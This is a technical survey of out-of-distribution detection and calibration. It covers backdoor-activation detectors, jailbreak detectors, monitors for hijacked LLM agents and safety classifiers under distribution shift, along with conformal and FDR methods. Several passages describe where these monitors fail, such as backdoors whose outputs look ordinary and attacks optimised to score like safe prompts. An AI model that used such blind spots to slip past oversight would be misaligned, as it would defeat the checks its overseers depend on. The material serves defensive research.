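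The score still separated activated backdoors from normal traffic on every task. Wen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 on maths problems, 0.979 on chat, 0.965 on programming and 0.874 on summaries. They recommend recalibrating on recent traffic from the service instead of building a detector for each task. Summaries may remain harder after recalibration because their normal acceptance rates vary more and lie closer to those of activated backdoors.

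Changing what the backdoor does can make the same score uninformative. When the backdoor made the model promote a brand in conversations about technology, the responses resembled ordinary ones and the AUROC was 0.572. That is so close to the 0.5 expected by chance that no threshold would make the score useful on its own.

### Curated prompts and real users

Developers often calibrate detectors on curated prompts because these are easy to obtain. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how jailbreak detectors calibrated this way perform on real users' prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the model, and a fifth measures how improbable the text is.

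They first set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 curated prompts, then reset it on about 1,000 prompts from real users and tested it on 500 others. The table shows the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak.

| Detector | False alarms on real users, curated threshold | Jailbreaks detected, curated threshold | False alarms on real users, reset threshold | Jailbreaks detected, reset threshold |
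|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Improbable text | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

With the curated thresholds, MTK looks best and GradSafe is 19 percentage points behind. When the false-alarm rates are similar, GradSafe's detection rate is 13 points higher than MTK's. Much of MTK's apparent lead came from rejecting almost a quarter of real users' prompts. Across the four language models, MTK's false-alarm rate with curated thresholds ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

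The excess false alarms arose because the curated prompts scored lower than real ones, not because the calibration set was small. Sampling error with 200 prompts could plausibly produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and MTK did better when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on an equally small set of real prompts. Occasionally the curated threshold was too high instead. On the model Mistral, the curated threshold for HiddenDetect gave only 2.6% false alarms, and resetting it raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

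#### Misses that remain after recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues divide the remaining misses into two groups. In a ranking failure, the score barely separates attacks from benign prompts. On Llama-3, for example, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 on one attack family and detected none of its attacks. In what they call an operating-point failure, the score ranks most attacks above most benign prompts but below the highest-scoring ones. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on the same family but detected only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. It detected all of them at a rate of 7.6%.

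In the threshold failure that Biswas describes for the judge, the developer could move the threshold and keep the intended false-alarm rate. In this second group, the threshold is already correct for that rate, so the developer must accept more false alarms or change the score. A stricter false-alarm target makes the problem worse. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector that used the model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection, although one had an average AUROC of 0.962.

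Changing the score to catch a missed family of malicious prompts can lower detection of other families. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of benign and malicious examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious ones with examples resembling the missed family. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who changes the score to fix one miss therefore has to measure detection again under every other shift.

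### Recalibrating after a detected change

Benign traffic keeps changing, so a developer may want an automatic monitor that signals when recalibration is due. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a monitor on four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much.

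The monitor also needs calibrating. Leong set its threshold on one source of harmless prompts, then ran the monitor on a mixture that included chat, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. The traffic had changed, but all the prompts were harmless, so a developer who treated the alarms as attacks would have been wrong.

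Setting a new threshold requires inputs that have been checked and found benign, which an alarm does not supply. Leong therefore tried to reuse the old calibration inputs, giving more weight to those that resembled the new traffic. To find the weights, Leong trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones using the safety classifier's features. For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old from new so completely that practically all 300 old inputs received the minimum weight. Because these weights were equal, the calibration was almost unchanged.

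The goal was for a set of possible labels to contain the true one 90% of the time. On rephrased harmful prompts, this share fell by 72.5 percentage points for the classifier ShieldGemma, and reweighting recovered 0.5 points. Reducing the features to 32 numbers before computing the weights worked much better on a different shift, real jailbreak prompts, where the share rose from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma and from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so these results don't show how well reweighting would handle a change in harmless traffic.

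Recalibrating on all the traffic that arrives after an alarm would be dangerous, because high-scoring attacks would raise the threshold, just as the blank frames did in the contaminated calibration set. Someone has to label the attacks and remove them first, and the developer could use the same labels to run the re-tuned threshold test.

#### Changes that leave the scores alone

A monitor that uses only scores cannot detect a change that leaves the scores the same. Leong demonstrated this with 22 attacks optimised against one of the classifiers, which scored most of them at about 0.01, like safe prompts. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, but the runs reused the same 22 attacks, so they do not give a general miss rate. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the detector still works, because there may also be no alarm when the score is uninformative.

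Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, prove a general version for a different task. Their calibrated class is a set of known attack methods, and their detector looks for a stream of attacks from a new method. It computes a p-value for each prompt under each known method, and raises an alarm only if no known method explains the recent prompts. They prove that if prompts arrive independently, a new method whose p-values have the same distribution as those of a known method is a blind spot like those described earlier, however long the detector runs.

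When the distributions do differ, using more prompts can help detect the change. In tests with eleven attack methods, a version that used the whole history detected 64.8% of switches to an unseen method, compared with 45.8% for a version that used only the last 12 prompts. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method.

How well the first version detected a held-out method had a correlation of 0.98 with how far that method's scores were from those of the nearest known method. Qian and colleagues calculated this distance from prompts produced by the held-out method, so a developer can use it to explain a miss once samples are available, but not to predict whether the detector will detect the next new method.

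## Interpreting acceptances and alarms in a stream of inputs

An operator who sees a detector accept or reject an input wants to know how likely that decision is to be right. This depends on ID recall, on β and on π, the share of incoming inputs that are OOD. Bayes' rule combines them:

share of accepted inputs that are OOD = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

share of alarms that are real = πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

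An alarm is any rejection, and it is real if the input is OOD.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and recall is 95%. The detector accepts 8,550 of the 9,000 ID inputs and rejects 450. If it rejects 5% of OOD inputs (β = 5%), it accepts 950 of them, so 10% of the 9,500 accepted inputs are OOD. Of the 500 rejected inputs, 50 are OOD, which is also 10%. Since 10% of all inputs were OOD to begin with, neither an acceptance nor an alarm tells the operator anything about whether an input is OOD. If β is 90%, only 100 of the 8,650 accepted inputs (about 1.2%) are OOD, as are 900 of the 1,350 rejected inputs (two thirds).

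An accepted input can be slightly more likely to be OOD than an input picked at random from the traffic. The brightness score described earlier rejected only 0.01% of inputs when the range of brightness narrowed. If such inputs made up 10% of the traffic, they would make up 10.5% of what the detector accepts. This is the worst case at 95% recall, since a β of zero also gives 10.5%. The recall guarantee therefore limits the OOD share of accepted inputs, but only to slightly more than π, which the operator may not know.

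### Rare OOD inputs

An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is OOD by β/α, where β is the fraction of OOD inputs that raise an alarm and α is the fraction of in-distribution inputs that do. At 95% recall, α is 0.05, so this factor is at most 20. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the odds are 1 to 99 before an alarm and at most 20 to 99 after it. Even if the detector catches every OOD input, only about 17% of its alarms are correct.

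*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 of those records and raises false alarms on 1 in 100,000 of the others, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises false alarms on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore alarms that were so often false, even if there were few enough to investigate. Nearly every record without an alarm is harmless, but mainly because 99.998% of all records are harmless.

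Test sets can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has redirected. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. A detector they trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and raised false alarms on 19% of harmless sessions. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, 7.6% of this detector's alarms are real, or about 12 false alarms for each real one.

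The share of the same detector's alarms that are real also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. It would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all came from a set chosen to be difficult.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested a released monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC was nearly the same with two different language models (0.930 and 0.934), but its standard decision rule gave a false-alarm rate of 17.3% with the first and 3.8% with the second. At a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of alarms would be real with the first model and 32.0% with the second.

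Calibration on ID inputs cannot guarantee that any share of alarms is real, because β could be zero. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) makes this point about robot failure detectors and obtains a guarantee by bounding both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For example, when 20% of runs fail, a detector that catches at least 80% of failures and raises an alarm on at most 5% of successful runs will have at least 80% real alarms. Computing this bound still requires knowing the failure rate, which can change from one task to the next.

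### What a conformal p-value measures

A detector can report how unusual an input is instead of only accepting or rejecting it. With n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of an input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1).

If 19 of 1,000 calibration signs score at least as high as a new sign, its p-value is 20/1,001, or about 2%. Rejecting every input with a p-value of α or less gives the same decisions as the split conformal threshold. By the same rank argument, an ID input has a p-value of 2% or less with probability at most 2%.

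The probability that the new sign is ID depends on the OOD share and the scores of OOD inputs. The calculation of a conformal p-value uses neither, so the sign's p-value does not mean that it has a 2% chance of being ID. The American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) warns against reading any p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. A p-value describes how well the data fit the hypothesis.

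Suppose ID scores are standard normal and a shift adds 3 to every OOD score. A p-value of 2% corresponds to a score of about 2.05, which is 5.3 times as likely for an OOD input as for an ID one. An input with this score still has a 63% chance of being ID if 10% of inputs are OOD, and a 95% chance if 1% are. If the score carried no information, these chances would be 90% and 99%, whatever the p-value.

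A large p-value shows only that an input's score is typical of ID inputs. It is not evidence that the input is ID, because OOD inputs that the score fails to detect have typical scores too.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

If someone has to investigate every alarm, the designer may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of false alarms in a batch, counting a batch with no alarms as zero. Suppose the designer wants it to be at most f. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a threshold for a batch of m inputs as follows:

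1. Calculate the p-value of each input.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest with f × k/m, for every k from 1 to m.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
5. Reject the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its limit, accept the whole batch.

For a batch of ten inputs with f = 10%, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.5% and 3.8%, and the other six are above 20%. The third p-value exceeds its limit of 3%, but the fourth is below its limit of 4%, so the procedure rejects all four inputs.

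The limits come from counting the expected false alarms. At most a share t of ID inputs have p-values of t or less, so a batch of m inputs should contain at most about m × t such ID inputs. If the procedure rejects k inputs at t = f × k/m, at most about f × k of them should be false alarms, which is a share f of the rejections. The guarantee needs a separate proof because the procedure chooses k after seeing the p-values, which this count does not take into account.

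The proof must also handle dependence among the p-values in a batch, since they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues prove that this is a form of positive dependence under which the procedure still keeps the FDR to at most f times the share of the batch that is ID. Their theorem assumes that scores are continuous and that the ID test inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. Consecutive video frames do not meet the independence assumption.

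Fisher's rule, used earlier to combine several scores for one input, can also combine the p-values of a whole batch to test whether it contains any OOD inputs. However, Bates and colleagues show that the standard version of this test, designed for a 5% false alarm rate, has a rate of about 20.5% when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set. The rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration set.

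#### What the average leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and batches. Suppose 99 of 100 batches contain only ID inputs, and the last contains one OOD input, which the procedure rejects. With f = 10%, about ten of the all-ID batches may also produce an alarm, so the operator could see about ten false alarms and one real one even though the guarantee holds.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, add that an analyst loses the guarantee by changing f after looking at the data, for instance by raising it from 5% to 10% because the first setting gave too few alarms. They instead provide an upper limit on the share of the batch's alarms that are false. The limit holds at every threshold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so the analyst can choose a threshold after seeing the data.

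Bates and colleagues protect against an unlucky calibration set by adjusting the p-values upwards. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%. The second change matters more because the procedure depends on very small p-values.

### A valid procedure that finds nothing

A detector that accepts every input has an FDR of zero. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, therefore ask when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can find any OOD inputs. They measure its power, the average share of a batch's OOD inputs that it rejects.

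Suppose there are 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and an FDR target of 10%. However unusual an input is, its p-value cannot be below 1/1,001. The procedure can reject k inputs only if

1/1,001 ≤ 0.10 × k/1,000,

which requires k to be at least 10. If the batch contains ten OOD inputs that all score above every ID input, each has a p-value of 1/1,001. The tenth-smallest p-value then just meets its limit of 1/1,000, so the procedure rejects all ten and power is 1.

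With five such inputs, power falls to 0.031. The procedure now needs at least five ID inputs with p-values as small as theirs. This almost never happens unless the five highest-scoring ID inputs, out of 1,000 in the calibration set and 995 in the batch, all come from the batch. Each has roughly a one-half chance of coming from the batch, so the chance that all five do is about 1/32, or 0.031. When they do, the procedure finds all five OOD inputs, but at least half of its alarms are false.

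Improving the score cannot help, because the separation is already perfect. A threshold at the highest calibration score would catch all five OOD inputs with about one false alarm on average. The share of alarms that are false would average about 13%, slightly above the target. The developer could accept that or collect more calibration data. With 1,999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,000, so five OOD inputs are enough and power is 1.

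A smaller increase in the number of calibration inputs can slightly reduce power. With 1,100 calibration inputs, power falls to 0.024, because the procedure still needs five ID inputs to outscore the whole calibration set, and each is now less likely to do so.

#### Equal AUROC, unequal power

Hennhöfer and Preisach then simulated imperfect scores, again with 1,000 calibration inputs, batches of 1,000 and a 10% target. OOD inputs made up 5% of each batch. Two of the scores had an AUROC of 0.9. The values of β below follow from the distributions they used.

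| Score | AUROC | β at 5% false rejections | β at 0.5% false rejections | Power of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 37% | 4% | 0.02% |
| Second | 0.9 | 72% | 56% | 49.5% |

Bayes' rule explains the difference. For 90% of alarms to be real when 5% of inputs are OOD, β must be at least 171 times the false-rejection rate. The first score's β is never more than nine times that rate at any threshold. The second score ranks many OOD inputs above almost all ID ones, but gives other OOD inputs values typical of ID inputs. Another score with an AUROC of only 0.8 had a power of 9.6%, far above that of the first score in the table.

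Adjusting p-values to protect against unlucky calibration sets can remove most of the power. In a simulation with normal scores, a shift of 3 and 50 OOD inputs in each batch of 1,000, power was 55.7% without the adjustment, but 31% of the calibration sets gave an FDR above the target. The adjustment by Bates and colleagues, at 90% confidence, reduced that share to at most 2%, but it also reduced power to 0.1%. It raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.46%, so the procedure needs at least 46 very unusual inputs in a batch before it can flag any, instead of ten. With 5,000 calibration inputs, power with the adjustment was 48.1%.

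#### Eight real datasets

Hennhöfer and Preisach also tested three detectors on eight datasets of numerical records, using batches of 100 inputs with five OOD inputs each. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC on each dataset.

| Dataset | AUROC | β at 0.5% false rejections | Power, 100 calibration inputs | Power, 2,000 calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 97.8% | 0.8% | 95.8% |
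| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 35.9% | 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 20.6% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Annthyroid | 0.939 | 25.2% | 1.0% | 12.1% |
| Mammography | 0.884 | 17.8% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 42.3% | 0.0% | 33.5% |
| Magic Gamma | 0.779 | 21.2% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Campaign | 0.773 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

With 100 calibration inputs, even a perfect score would have a power of 2.6%, so the calibration set was too small for any detector. With 2,000, the size of the set no longer limited power, yet power was below 15% for 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector. Across those combinations, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with β at 0.5% false rejections. Increasing the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 inputs changed power by at most 3.3 percentage points. On PageBlocks, replacing the worst of the three detectors with the best raised power from 3.2%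 to 25.0%.

A developer can work out the limit from the calibration set before training anything, but needs labelled OOD inputs to measure β.

#### Decisions that depend on the batch

Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the same input can trigger an alarm in one batch and pass in another. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.99, Hennhöfer and Preisach placed one OOD input in batches of different sizes without changing its p-value. The procedure rejected it 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. Replacing nine ID inputs in the larger batch with OOD ones raised the rate to 69.9%. The designer therefore has to fix the batches before seeing the p-values.

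A car cannot wait for 1,000 signs before acting on the first, so it needs an online procedure, which decides on each input as it arrives. Some of these procedures improve with later feedback on whether each decision was right. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) notes that existing procedures seldom use this feedback systematically. In a 20-image example in *Online selective conformal inference* (2025), a new method that uses feedback raised eight alarms, one of them false, while three earlier methods raised none. Such methods are better suited to a fraud team that investigates each case than to a car, which is never told what a sign was.

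### Updating the detector from its own stream

A developer may let the detector keep learning from the inputs it receives instead of recalibrating it by hand. If those inputs are unlabeled, the detector can learn to accept out-of-distribution inputs.

The simplest update recalculates the threshold as the 95th percentile of all recent scores. The detector then always rejects about 5% of traffic, so β cannot exceed 5%/π. That limit is 50% when 10% of inputs are OOD and 25% when 20% are. In the earlier example with normal scores and a shift of 3, 10% OOD traffic raises the threshold from 1.64 to about 3.03 and cuts β from 91% to 49%.

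Recalibrating on only accepted inputs lowers the threshold instead, just as deleting the top calibration scores did. If the developer does this every week and all the inputs are ID, recall falls from 95% to about 90%, then to about 86%.

If a detector stores the inputs it accepts as familiar examples, each acceptance can widen the region it accepts. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest stored input, the threshold is 1 and the only stored input is at 0. The detector accepts an OOD input at 0.9 and stores it. It would originally have rejected an input at 1.8, but that input is now 0.9 from a stored one, so the detector accepts and stores it too. It can then accept an input at 2.7, even though the threshold is still 1.

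*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studied such loops in 96 settings with images, text and documents. One detector stored the inputs that looked most familiar, as in the example above. Another stored the inputs that looked most unusual and raised the scores of similar inputs. When OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, the first detector lost an average of 0.026 in AUROC compared with a version that did not update. The second lost 0.163, and more than 90% of the inputs it stored as OOD examples were ID. The loop that leads a detector to accept more OOD inputs therefore had a real but fairly mild effect in these tests, and the severe damage came from storing ID inputs as OOD examples.

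#### When the store fills with mistakes

Let ρ be the share of stored examples that are wrong. Balachandran found that the chance of the next example being wrong was close to a straight line, a + bρ. The store settles where the two are equal:

ρ = a/(1 − b).

If ρ is 1 or more, or if b is at least 1, the store eventually fills with mistakes. For the detector with the OOD store, the overall estimates were a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which give a ρ of about 91%. With the same a and a b of 0.5, ρ would be less than 10%.

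These overall estimates combine streams with very different OOD shares. When 1% of inputs were OOD, a was 0.94 and b was 0.03, so existing mistakes had little effect on new ones. The detector stored a fixed share of every batch, and most batches contained no OOD inputs, so it had to store ID ones. When half the inputs were OOD, a was 0.02 and b was 0.90, so feedback was much stronger, but the predicted ρ was only 20%. "Self-poisoning" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for the worst cases, because the fixed quota caused most of the mistakes in them.

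#### Deciding what to store with a frozen reference

The proposed correction, WARDEN, selects what to store using a fixed score and a fixed reserve of ID inputs. It stores an input as OOD only if its p-value against that reserve is very small, at most about 0.6% in the main experiments, and it can store nothing from a batch. Earlier mistakes no longer affect what the detector stores, so the loop cannot start. In those experiments, at most 11.1% of the stored examples were wrong, and the average false-rejection rate was 5.6% against a permitted 10%.

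Even with the safer store, WARDEN rejected a median of 11 percentage points fewer OOD inputs than the fixed score alone did with the full 10% allowance, because WARDEN reserved half the allowance for comparisons with the store. In these tests, leaving the score fixed would have worked better than updating it.

The guarantee also limits contamination only in a store of OOD examples. ID inputs rarely have small p-values, so only a small share of them enter that store by mistake. No p-value similarly limits how many OOD inputs enter a store of ID examples, because OOD inputs can have large p-values as often as ID inputs do. When Balachandran moved the features of OOD inputs most of the way towards those of ID inputs, β fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while false rejections stayed within the limit.

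#### Drift or contamination

A fixed threshold can reject more ID inputs than intended. In the same 96 settings, thresholds set on training data to reject 10% of ID inputs rejected 19.4% of later ID inputs. Balachandran's second method, CDC, recalculates the threshold from unlabelled traffic but allows for an estimated share of OOD inputs. If the permitted false-rejection rate is 10% and at most 10% of traffic is OOD, CDC rejects no more than 9% of all traffic. At least 90 of every 100 inputs are then ID, so even if all 9 rejected inputs were ID, the false-rejection rate would be at most 10%. CDC also leaves a margin for sampling error.

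CDC kept false rejections within the 10% limit in all 1,695 tests where the ID inputs had drifted enough to matter, and the average rate was 4.2%. Its median β was about two thirds of what a threshold set on correctly labelled current ID inputs would have achieved.

Some of that loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose unusually high scores become more common. The ID inputs may have changed, or OOD inputs resembling the rarest ID inputs may have started to arrive. Balachandran constructs two such cases in which the unlabelled scores have exactly the same distribution, so any method that sees only the scores must treat them alike. If it keeps false rejections at or below α in the first case, then in the second

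β ≤ α/[π + α(1 − π)].

With α = 10%, β is at most 69% when 5% of inputs are OOD and at most 53% when 10% are OOD. A threshold set with labels could reject all of these OOD inputs without exceeding the same false-rejection rate. Checking a random sample of the rejected inputs by hand would distinguish the two cases, because every rejected input in the first case is ID.

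## Guaranteeing rejection with extra data or assumptions

The impossibility theorems show that ID data alone cannot give a lower bound on β. The extra information needed can come from unlabelled traffic with a known limit on its OOD share, labelled OOD examples, assumptions about where OOD inputs can lie, or a proof about the inputs near a given OOD example.

### Unlabelled traffic with a limit on its OOD share

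Biologists who survey streams catch some insects whose species are missing from their classifier's training data. They may have no labelled examples of these species but still know roughly what share of a catch those species make up. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn this knowledge into a guarantee on β. The method needs a clean sample of ID inputs and an unlabelled sample that mixes ID and OOD inputs.

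At any threshold, the acceptance rate in the mixed sample is a weighted average of the ID and OOD acceptance rates. If a is the OOD share, rearranging gives

OOD acceptance = [mixture acceptance − (1 − a) × ID acceptance] / a.

Suppose 10% of the mixed sample is OOD (a = 0.1), and the detector accepts 95% of the clean sample and 87.5% of the mixed one. The OOD acceptance rate is then (0.875 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.20, so the detector rejects 80% of OOD inputs (β = 0.8). This calculation requires no labelled OOD inputs.

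The algorithm uses this formula to set the threshold:

1. Freeze the score and calculate it for both samples.
2. Estimate the OOD acceptance rate at every observed score.
3. Set τ to the highest score at which the estimate is no more than q, the permitted share of missed OOD inputs.

Taking the highest such score keeps false rejections as low as possible but doesn't guarantee a limit on them. With a random score, a β of 95% means rejecting 95% of ID inputs too. If ID scores are standard normal and a shift adds 3 to every score, a β of 95% requires a threshold of 1.36, which gives an ID recall of 91%.

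#### The amount of data needed

Dividing by *a* magnifies sampling errors. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the mixture acceptance rate becomes an error of 0.10 in the OOD acceptance rate, so the estimate of β could be 70% or 90% instead of 80%.

Liu and colleagues prove that β is at least 1 − q − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each sample contains n independent inputs and

n > ½ × ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − a)/a]².

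The allowance for sampling error is ε. The proof starts from a standard inequality that limits how far a sample's acceptance rates can be from the true rates at all thresholds at once. The formula multiplies errors in the mixed sample by 1/a and errors in the clean sample by (1 − a)/a, and these two factors add up to (2 − a)/a. For a = 10% the sum is 19, so both samples' acceptance rates must be accurate to about 0.26 percentage points to keep the OOD rate within 5 points.

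With q and ε both at 5%, the theorem guarantees a β of at least 90% with 95% confidence for these sample sizes:

| OOD share of the mixed sample | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 1% | 35 million |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 50% | 7,900 |

The extended version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), also shows how to divide a fixed budget between the samples. An almost equal split is best when OOD inputs are rare, and the mixed sample should be larger when they are common.

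The theorem requires more data than the method usually needs. In simulations with nine features, samples of 100 to 10,000 inputs and a target β of 95%, the algorithm often missed the target when the samples and the OOD share were small, but generally met it when they were larger. On real data, the false-rejection rate depended mostly on the score. Liu and colleagues treated some classes in six numerical datasets as OOD and found false-rejection rates from 0.06% to 85.05%. A biologist could accept the lower rate, but at the higher one the detector would send most of the familiar insects for inspection.

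#### Errors in the assumed share

The theorem also holds if a is an upper limit on the true share. If the developer assumes 20% when the true share is 10%, the estimated OOD acceptance rate in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.575, because the formula counts some ID inputs as OOD and the detector accepts ID inputs more often than OOD inputs. The algorithm then lowers the threshold, so β still meets its target but ID recall falls. In tests on the six datasets, overstating the share by at most one percentage point raised β by up to 4.7 points and false rejections by up to 24.6 points.

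Understating the share is dangerous because it inflates the estimated β. An assumed share of 8% gives an estimate of almost 99% when the true value is 80%. An assumed share of 5% gives an acceptance rate of −0.55, which is impossible, so the mistake is at least easy to notice.

The two samples alone cannot provide the upper limit. Any share above the true one also fits the data, because some OOD inputs might look exactly like ID ones. Liu and colleagues tested nine ways of estimating the share, and several were accurate with enough data, but none guarantees an upper limit. Their own estimator, one of the best overall, seriously underestimated the share on one dataset.

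The limit therefore has to come from expert knowledge or from checking some of the traffic by hand. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen inputs turn out to be OOD, the 95% upper confidence bound on the OOD share is about 7.6%. The chance that this bound is wrong adds to δ.

Overstating the share of OOD inputs is safe only if the detector accepts OOD inputs no more often than ID ones at every threshold. The brightness score does not meet this condition when the range of brightness narrows. If the true share is 10% and the assumed share is 20%, a detector set to miss 5% of these OOD inputs would miss 6.7% with unlimited data.

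The method also attributes any difference between the clean and mixed samples to OOD inputs. Suppose the ID inputs in the mixed sample have drifted, and the detector accepts 94% of them instead of 95%. In the example, the estimated β rises to 89% while the true value stays at 80%.

The OOD share may change after calibration, but the OOD inputs must still come from the same Q. Liu and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose a new Q in response to the detector. The guarantee is also only an average over Q, so a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar insects may miss every specimen of a rare species.

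### Labelled OOD examples

With labelled examples from Q, the rank argument can guarantee rejection instead of recall. Suppose the manufacturer has 99 photographs of snowy signs that were not used in training, and sets the threshold just below their fifth-lowest score. A new snow photograph is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the detector rejects it for at least 95 of those ranks. This guarantees a β of 95%, averaged over calibration sets. The guarantee requires at least 19 examples, as it does for 95% recall.

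The guarantee requires future OOD inputs to be exchangeable with the labelled ones. Photographs from one snowstorm may not represent the next, and a guarantee based on them doesn't cover Austrian signs. If the developer pools several kinds of shift, the guarantee covers only their average, so a β of 90% could mean 100% for snow and 80% for foreign signs. Calibrating a threshold for each kind and using the lowest one guarantees β for every kind included, but lowers recall further. The developer cannot reuse examples from outlier exposure for calibration, because the model was trained to give them high scores.

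#### When the two targets conflict

ID calibration gives the lowest threshold that meets the recall target, and OOD calibration gives the highest threshold that meets the rejection target. If the first is no higher than the second, any threshold from the first to the second meets both targets. Otherwise no threshold does.

For standard normal ID scores and a shift that adds 3, 95% recall requires a threshold of at least 1.64, and a β of 95% requires one of at most 1.36. The shift would have to add at least 3.29 for the two to be compatible. The developer then has a few options:

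- **Give up some of one target.** A threshold of 1.36 gives 91% recall with a β of 95%, and a threshold of 1.64 gives the reverse. The choice depends on whether a false rejection or a missed OOD input does more harm.
- **Use both thresholds.** The detector accepts scores up to 1.36, rejects scores above 1.64 and sends those in between to a person or a slower check. It then wrongly rejects only 5% of ID inputs and wrongly accepts only 5% of OOD inputs, while 3.8% of each kind fall in between. This helps only if the system has a useful third action.
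- **Improve the score or the input.** A better score can help if the current one is wasting information. In the example with brighter signs, however, the error rates of any detector add up to at least 13%, so no score could bring both below 5%. The car would need more information, such as several photographs of each sign.

If none of these is acceptable, the developer should not promise both targets for that shift.

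#### Testing one fixed threshold

Shipping the detector only when the two calibrated thresholds are compatible introduces a selection effect, because lucky calibration sets are more likely to pass. It is cleaner to fix the threshold first and then test it on labelled OOD inputs that had no influence on it. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring industrial images, does this for a different kind of error. It freezes the whole system and then calculates an exact upper bound on the error rate from held-out labelled images.

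For the sign detector, this is the earlier test on snow images, which gave an upper bound on the miss rate. Unlike the guarantee from the rank argument, that bound applies to the particular threshold the manufacturer ships.

Trying several candidates weakens the guarantee. *SafeRestore* notes that if each of five systems has a 10% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 50%. A developer with five candidate thresholds can restore the 10% limit by testing each at 2%.

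### Assumptions about where OOD inputs lie

A developer who knows something about the geometry of P and Q may not need OOD examples. Besides the negative results above, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection becomes learnable under several such assumptions. Their general method is to accept an input only if it would be ID under every pair of P and Q consistent with the training data. This makes β 100% from the start but leaves open how much data the detector needs for good recall.

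#### A known distance between ID and OOD inputs

If every possible OOD input is more than a distance r from every possible ID input, a detector can reject all OOD inputs by accepting exactly the inputs within r of a training input. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold fixed at r. Its ID recall approaches 100% as the training set grows.

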